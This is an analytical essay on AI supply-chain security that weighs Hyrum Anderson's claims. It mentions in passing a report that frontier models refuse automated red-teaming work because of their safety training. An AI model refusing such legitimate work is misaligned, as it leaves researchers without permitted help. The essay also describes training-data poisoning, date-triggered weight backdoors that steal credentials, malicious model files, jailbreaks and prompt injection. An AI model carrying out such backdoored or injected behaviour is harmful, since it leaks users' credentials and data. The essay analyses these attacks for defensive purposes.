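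Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, however, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part, argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all. If so, the 2023 paper addressed the more important problem.

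Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for an easier way in and found one in public comment sections. They detected comments on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

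0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000, which is within reach of a bot. Siva Kumar's mention of Common Crawl thus has some support after all, though by a different route and without the $60 price.

However, the calculation overstates what an attacker could achieve. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words). Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples also weakened the effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the heaviest dose of these comments raised the preference for the favoured name by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning.

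A company that fine-tunes a model on outside data can't count on that protection, because any poison in that data arrives in the last stage of training. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that can survive defences applied to the data itself. Mixing in clean examples can weaken the attack, but the company needs a large enough set of examples it has reason to trust.

### Hidden code in model files

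A company that downloads a finished model also faces the more familiar danger that the file contains malware. Some common formats for storing models, including Python's pickle format, can carry instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. An attacker can use these instructions to take over the computer.

Anderson announced the AI Risk Database, a free tool to address this risk, at BlueHat IL in March 2023. It covered more than 170,000 public models, and Anderson likened it to VirusTotal, which checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs at once. The database listed each model's files, the results of a search for dangerous commands in them, and, for some models, scores for how they coped with altered inputs. Robust Intelligence reported dozens of repositories with unsafe or vulnerable components. However, all the dangerous commands it had found by then seemed to be harmless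 or intended for research and demonstration, and the company had planted some of them itself. These findings showed that public model files could carry dangerous code, but gave no evidence that criminals were using them.

"We want this to be VirusTotal for AI," Anderson said of the AI Risk Database in August 2023, according to OODA Loop. That month MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, announced an open-source version and a plan to host it. MITRE put it online, but the public reports it was meant to draw on look thin. The top report on MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database* page describes a jailbreak of an early open model, Falcon-40b-instruct. It was posted by a user called "drhyrum", presumably Anderson, and has five upvotes. The other four reports on the page come from Indiana University, a partner in the project, and have one upvote between them.

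The scanning did better at Cisco. In February 2025 Anderson and Jesse Munos announced in a Cisco post that the company's existing products for protecting computers and email would block known malicious model files. In August he and Alie Fordyce announced that Cisco would scan every public file on Hugging Face, a library that then held nearly 1.9 million models and gained another every seven seconds. The scanner is an updated version of ClamAV, a free antivirus program that Hugging Face had already used for some years. According to Cisco, ClamAV was also the only program on VirusTotal that could detect malicious models. This is closer to Anderson's original idea than the database was, because the check happens where people get their models and doesn't depend on volunteers to write reports.

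### Models trained to misbehave

These scans look for code. Cisco says its Cerberus scanner, which checks new models on Hugging Face, looks for signs such as attempts to run commands, contact other computers or disguise a program. A model trained to misbehave can do so without any such code. Its file can contain only weights, the numbers set during training, which look much like any other model's.

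In their February post for Cisco, Anderson and Munos list backdoors in weights and poisoned training data among the risks, but the upgrade blocks neither. The five threats it does block all involve code or its execution. The headline, *Your Endpoint Is Secure Against AI Supply Chain Attacks*, therefore overstates the protection.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes an attack that such a scan would miss. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent (one whose weights anyone can download) on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that the poisoned one had a 2026 system date and ended with an extra command that sent login credentials to an outsider. The finished agent did its normal work, and it stole credentials only when the date was in 2026, so a company testing it in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong.

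Tools that examine model weights are still immature. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on a scanner that correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same label, so that label doesn't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The scanner was also tested on models used in its development, which usually makes results look better than they would on unfamiliar models.

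Another partial answer to Anderson's question is to establish where a model came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes software that compares the structure and weights of two models to determine whether they share an origin. The software could expose a renamed model, but it can't show that the original was safe.

For now, a company is better off limiting what a model with a hidden backdoor could access. Anderson told Unusual Ventures that companies should treat a language model like an untrusted human user and keep from it any data that such a person shouldn't see. An agent without access to credentials can't leak them, regardless of how it was trained.

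### The library and the country of origin

Anderson warned Unusual Ventures that the danger extends beyond the model to the connected components a company uses to build its application. The library that hosts a model is also a risk, because companies trust it as well as the people who upload to it. An intruder who replaced files there could reach everyone who downloads them. Comparing a file with a hash stored elsewhere would reveal a later swap, which a scan at upload would miss.

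Organisations may also worry about who made a model. In their February 2025 post for Cisco, Anderson and Munos wrote that many companies had hurried to block powerful open models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek, under their security policies. AI teams, meanwhile, wanted such models because they were free and highly capable.

By August, Anderson's employer, Cisco, was selling controls based on where a model comes from. His post with Fordyce for the company advertised controls on models from "politically sensitive regions", and Cisco's description of Cerberus gives DeepSeek as an example. Such a rule is easy to apply, and it makes sense for a buyer who fears that a foreign government could pressure a developer. But a model's country of origin shows only who had an opportunity to plant a backdoor. Anyone can fine-tune an American open-weight model, as the *SilentCall* researchers fine-tuned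 theirs, and upload the result, so a company that blocks Chinese models still has to control what other models can do.

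## Red teaming and his advice to security chiefs

A company that can't verify a model by inspecting it can still attack its own product and see what breaks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, described red teaming as an independent team exploiting a system by any means possible. They argued that developers can estimate for themselves how much damage an attack would do, while a red team helps them judge how likely one is. "Any means" matters most to Anderson, whose AI red team attacked whole systems, with the model as only one step in the attack.

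### The Microsoft exercise

The best example is a case study in the backup slides of his BlueHat talk. The goal was a "noisy neighbour" attack, in which one cloud customer's programs use so much of a shared machine that other customers' programs run poorly.

The team logged in to a valid account with credentials obtained by phishing. The account had access it didn't need to storage where the company kept data and training code. The team used these to build its own copy of an internal model, then ran an algorithm against the copy to find a collection of inputs that fooled it. Finally, the team requested a new account, used it to ask for computing resources, and deployed the noisy neighbours, and the cloud service failed.

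The model was presumably used to decide which workloads could safely share a machine, though Anderson doesn't spell this out. It took private, internal input and showed nothing directly to users, so few people would have thought of it as a target. His slides don't name Microsoft, but the case matches his account on Security Unlocked of an Azure team that gained access and left him to break the model.

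Anderson drew four lessons. A model is one important element of a system's security. A model that has nothing to do with security can still cause a security failure. Keeping a model internal doesn't make it secure. And "fundamental cybersecurity hygiene" may matter most to machine learning security.

The exercise supports the point about hygiene well. Phishing and excessive permissions are old problems, and fixing either would have blocked this route before anyone reached the model. Real attackers rarely use algorithms like the one in this exercise, and it was practical here only because the team had already stolen what it needed to build a copy of the model. But better hygiene wouldn't have made the model itself harder to fool. The team finished the attack from a new account, so an intruder who had already collected the inputs that fooled the model might no longer have needed the stolen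 account. One exercise, with a starting point that the testers may have chosen, also isn't enough to rank hygiene against other defences, so Anderson is right to say "may".

### What to automate

Few companies can stage an exercise like that. In October 2023 Anderson said on Afternoon Cyber Tea that red teamers find failures through "expert knowledge and curiosity and tenacity", but that software could check for the simple ones. He compared these checks to unit tests, small programs that developers run automatically to confirm that each piece of their software still works. He said companies had no such regular routine for AI models. His slides from earlier that year described the methods for assessing AI as "mostly random".

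For a chatbot, such a check could replay a list of known jailbreaks whenever someone changes the model or the system prompt. The comparison with unit tests only goes so far, though, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in 100, a single test will usually miss it. The chance of seeing it succeed at least once in n independent attempts is

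1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A company therefore has to repeat each check many times, and even then a pass means only that the attack rarely works.

Microsoft's red team automated attacks with PyRIT, a tool discussed in the Talk Python episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. A language model fine-tuned for the purpose writes the attacks, and a second model or a set of rules can judge whether they worked. People can also edit an attack or decide the final score.

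By 2026 automation had reached the creative work that Anderson wanted to leave to experts. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson run Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers. In Latent Space's interview *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Kolter said that their automated system, Shade, was now "quite a bit better" than people at breaking models. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks but that he didn't think it was quite superhuman. Gray Swan sells automated red teaming, so both men have an interest in the result.

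Anderson's distinction between simple checks and creative attacks thus held for less than three years, and his own research on using one model to jailbreak another had begun to blur it in 2023. But human experts are still needed. Kolter said that training a system like Shade takes a lot of data from skilled human red teamers. Someone also has to decide what to attack before software can be given a fixed set of tasks. The Microsoft exercise went from phishing to file permissions to a resource-hungry program, and the hard part was seeing that these could be combined. People are probably still most useful for choosing targets and seeing such connections, while software makes most of the attempts.

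### How unprepared organisations were

Anderson and Siva Kumar call the security of text and image models "pitiable" in their book, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. The vast majority of the more than 80 organisations they surveyed had no plan for dataset theft or poisoning. Most of the industry "would not even know it happened", they wrote.

The story leaves out how the authors chose the organisations, who answered for them, and what exact share had no plan. O'Reilly's page for the book mentions hundreds of interviews but not how the survey was designed. Without those details, the result describes only the organisations the authors reached and is weak evidence for a claim about most of an industry.

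This survey is easily confused with a 2020 study by Siva Kumar and seven Microsoft colleagues, which did not involve Anderson. They interviewed 28 organisations, speaking at each to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields, and none was a startup. Only three said they secured their machine-learning systems, while 22 said they didn't and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most. One analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said of attacks on models, "This looks futuristic", and the same words head a section of the book's last chapter. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) mentions another study, whose 83 participants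 were individual practitioners.

Later polls also suggest poor preparation, though they come from companies with something to sell. HiddenLayer (2024), an AI security firm, surveyed 150 security and data-science leaders and reported that only 14% of IT leaders said their companies were planning and testing for attacks on AI models. In 2025 the compliance firm IO polled 3,000 security leaders in Britain and America, and 26% said they had suffered a data poisoning attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

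That figure is hard to reconcile with the book. If most organisations wouldn't have noticed poisoning in 2023, either detection improved enormously in two years or many respondents were counting something else. The second seems more likely, because a few hundred bad documents are hard to find in a training set. Companies without a plan for such incidents no longer have to invent one, because they can now use the Coalition for Secure AI's guide, *AI Incident Response* (2026).

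### His advice, step by step

Anderson told business leaders to adopt AI and "own the risks." In his interview with Unusual Ventures, he said the first step was to accept that AI carries inherent risks, after which a company can add layers of security to deter attackers and limit the damage.

The most useful of these layers is a trust boundary around the model, where software checks what passes through. Anderson treats a language model as an untrusted user because it is "a conduit between a user and the data". A user can also manipulate the model's outputs, so software should clean them before they reach other systems.

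Suppose a shop gives its chatbot access to customer records so that customers can ask about their orders. In a careless design, the chatbot's database login can read every record, and only its system prompt restricts it to discussing the records of the customer it is serving. A customer who jailbreaks the chatbot can then get any other customer's address.

Anderson's test is whether the shop would let that customer sit at a keyboard with the same login. It wouldn't, so the model shouldn't have the login either. Ordinary software identifies the customer, and the database returns only her records, whatever query the model sends, so a jailbreak shows her nothing she couldn't already see. If the model submits a refund request, separate software confirms that the order is hers and the amount is correct, and refers large refunds to an employee. The web page also removes any code from the model's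 reply before displaying it.

Checks like these can be very simple. Anderson and Siva Kumar tell audiences about an Alexa assistant that mistook a clip of a Beethoven concerto for an order of 100 frozen pizzas. A rule requiring confirmation for unusually large orders would have stopped the order without any improvement in speech recognition.

The keyboard test works less well if the shop's employees use the chatbot too. An employee may be entitled to read every record, so the model passes the test. But the model also reads complaints written by strangers, and a complaint could contain hidden instructions to send the records elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of untrusted data, private data and a way to send data out. The shop would do better to give the model only the access it would give the least trusted person whose text the model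 reads. If employees need the chatbot to have more access, the shop can remove its ability to send data out.

Anderson also wants companies to name the person who is responsible for their AI supply chain. They should know who measures the risk of each component and what engineers and leaders learn about it. Otherwise everyone can assume somebody else has checked. One respondent told Siva Kumar and colleagues that his organisation bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. Many security analysts assumed popular toolkits had already been tested against attacks on models.

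Anderson told Unusual Ventures that the most successful teams map their whole machine-learning process, score themselves on each step, and repeat the exercise every six months. Microsoft published a framework for this kind of assessment in 2021, while he worked there. Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022* describes seven technical areas, including data collection, model training and incident management, and an eighth area for security policies. Microsoft advised companies to add these to their existing security processes rather than set up separate ones. If the shop's supplier replaces the model, or a developer connects the chatbot to the refund system, the shop should score itself again straight away rather than wait for the next six-month review.

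Anderson holds the chief executive responsible as well as the security team, because generative AI brings ethical and operational risks along with the usual ones. His example of a failure without an attacker was Zillow, which used an algorithm to buy houses. The market data the algorithm had learned from went out of date, and Zillow lost $304 million, closed the project in 2021 and cut a quarter of its workforce. Likewise, the shop's chief executive should decide whether to let a chatbot start refunds at all.

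### McGraw's objection

Gary McGraw, a security veteran and co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, doubts that anyone can secure AI systems after they are built. He told the Associated Press that it was tempting to pretend "we can sprinkle some magic security dust" on them, patch them into submission or bolt special equipment on the side. Anderson's company was selling an AI firewall at the time, which is a fair example of such add-on equipment, though McGraw wasn't responding to Anderson.

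Anderson's position does offer a reply to McGraw. Most companies buy a finished model and have no say in its training, but they do design the product around it, including its trust boundaries. The restriction on the shop's database holds even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. McGraw's objection applies much more strongly to an AI firewall, which has to recognise an attack before it can stop it.

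However, the reply leaves the model as easy to fool as before. McGraw's complaint is aimed mainly at model developers, and Anderson has less to tell them. His slides encouraged researchers to join an OpenAI access programme and help make its models safe, but that still means finding faults after training.

### His predictions

Anderson's best-known comparison is that AI security in 2023 was where internet security was in 1999. In 2001, a worm called Code Red exploited a single-line error in Microsoft's web server software. The following January, as Siva Kumar and colleagues recount, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, which led to a process for building software securely. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005.

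That history supports Anderson's optimism, but it also supports McGraw's argument, since Microsoft improved by changing how it built software. The comparison is imperfect because engineers could find and correct the faulty line of code behind Code Red, while no such line makes a language model obey a stranger's instructions. AI security may therefore mature more slowly.

The comparison is too loose to test as a forecast of attacks. Anderson's timeline puts the mass theft of credit cards in 2005, six years after the pranks, so the equivalent for AI would come in about 2029. In 2026 Latent Space still described the first major breach through prompt injection as something that "may be inevitable", which is consistent with that timeline. Bruce Schneier, speaking to the Associated Press in August 2023, compared the situation with computer security 30 years earlier, in 1993. Both men meant that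 the field was immature, and neither date is a good basis for setting a budget.

In November 2023, Anderson predicted that hackers would find holes in AI fairly easily over the next year. He was right, but the prediction was safe, because about 2,200 people had already attacked leading language models at the DEF CON hacker convention that August. Robust Intelligence's *Observations from the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON* (2023), which Anderson didn't write, reports that they had 55 minutes each and averaged about three successes. Some of these were hardly security holes, such as asking about an invented place like the "Defcon Ocean of Africa" and letting the model make up facts about it. But participants also extracted system prompts and got models to ignore them. If anything, the year Anderson gave was too short. Microsoft's red team was still succeeding with basic techniques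 in October 2024, and Fredrikson said in 2026 that Gray Swan could still break the frontier models that developers brought to it.

He also expected companies to reorganise within two to three years to deal with security, ethical and operational risks together. That period ended in November 2026, and there is little evidence that they did. In the 2025 IO poll, 95% planned to invest in AI governance and policy enforcement, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), but a company can do that without changing who reports to whom. IO (2025) also reported that 54% of organisations admitted adopting AI too fast and were struggling to scale it back or secure it. This shows that the need Anderson saw was real, but not that companies reorganised to meet it.

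### Specialised models for security teams

At Cisco, Anderson has also argued that security teams should use smaller models trained for specific tasks instead of general language models. In an undated article for Splunk, *Swiss Army LLMs Won't Protect You. Purpose-Built Cybersecurity AI Will*, he writes that general models reach about 80% accuracy and that this is too low for jobs such as isolating a compromised network. The article cites a 2025 report, so it was published in 2025 or later.

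He doesn't name the test, the task or the models behind the 80%. An 80% success rate would be bad for sorting alerts. Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real attacks, and its model classifies 80% of both the real attacks and the harmless alerts correctly. It catches eight attacks and raises 1,998 false alarms. A specialised model with 99% accuracy would still raise about 100 false alarms for the same ten attacks, so the team has to ask any seller, including Cisco, for the false-alarm rate on the team's own data.

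Anderson's main example is Cisco's own security model. Cisco's *Foundation AI* claims that the company's small reasoning model shows such models can beat general ones "three orders of magnitude larger". The first model in the series has eight billion parameters, so a rival a thousand times larger would have eight trillion. Cisco built the first model by further training Llama, a general model from Meta, so the contrast with general models is less sharp than the article's title suggests.

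The claim about accuracy is out of date for the strongest models. Anderson wrote that "generalist models are not yet security specialists", but by 2026 general models could find vulnerabilities in software, and AI developers were paying Gray Swan to test their safeguards against people who wanted to use the models for cyberattacks. His arguments about privacy and cost hold up better. A hospital may have to keep its security logs on its own computers, and a small model can sort millions of entries there quickly and cheaply.

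Red teaming is a good argument for specialised models, though Anderson doesn't use it. Kolter said that frontier models are "extremely bad" at automated red teaming, mainly because their safety training makes them refuse, and that they don't get better at it just by getting bigger. Gray Swan had to train its own models to do it.

Anderson goes too far when he promises that narrow models will behave predictably enough to isolate computers or block logins on their own. He warns in his book that an attacker can fool a system at the very task it does well, and his red team did that to an internal model at Microsoft. An attacker who fooled a model that can block logins could lock out the security team. In 2023 he told organisations to think about what they let AI do automatically, and that advice also applies to Cisco's model.
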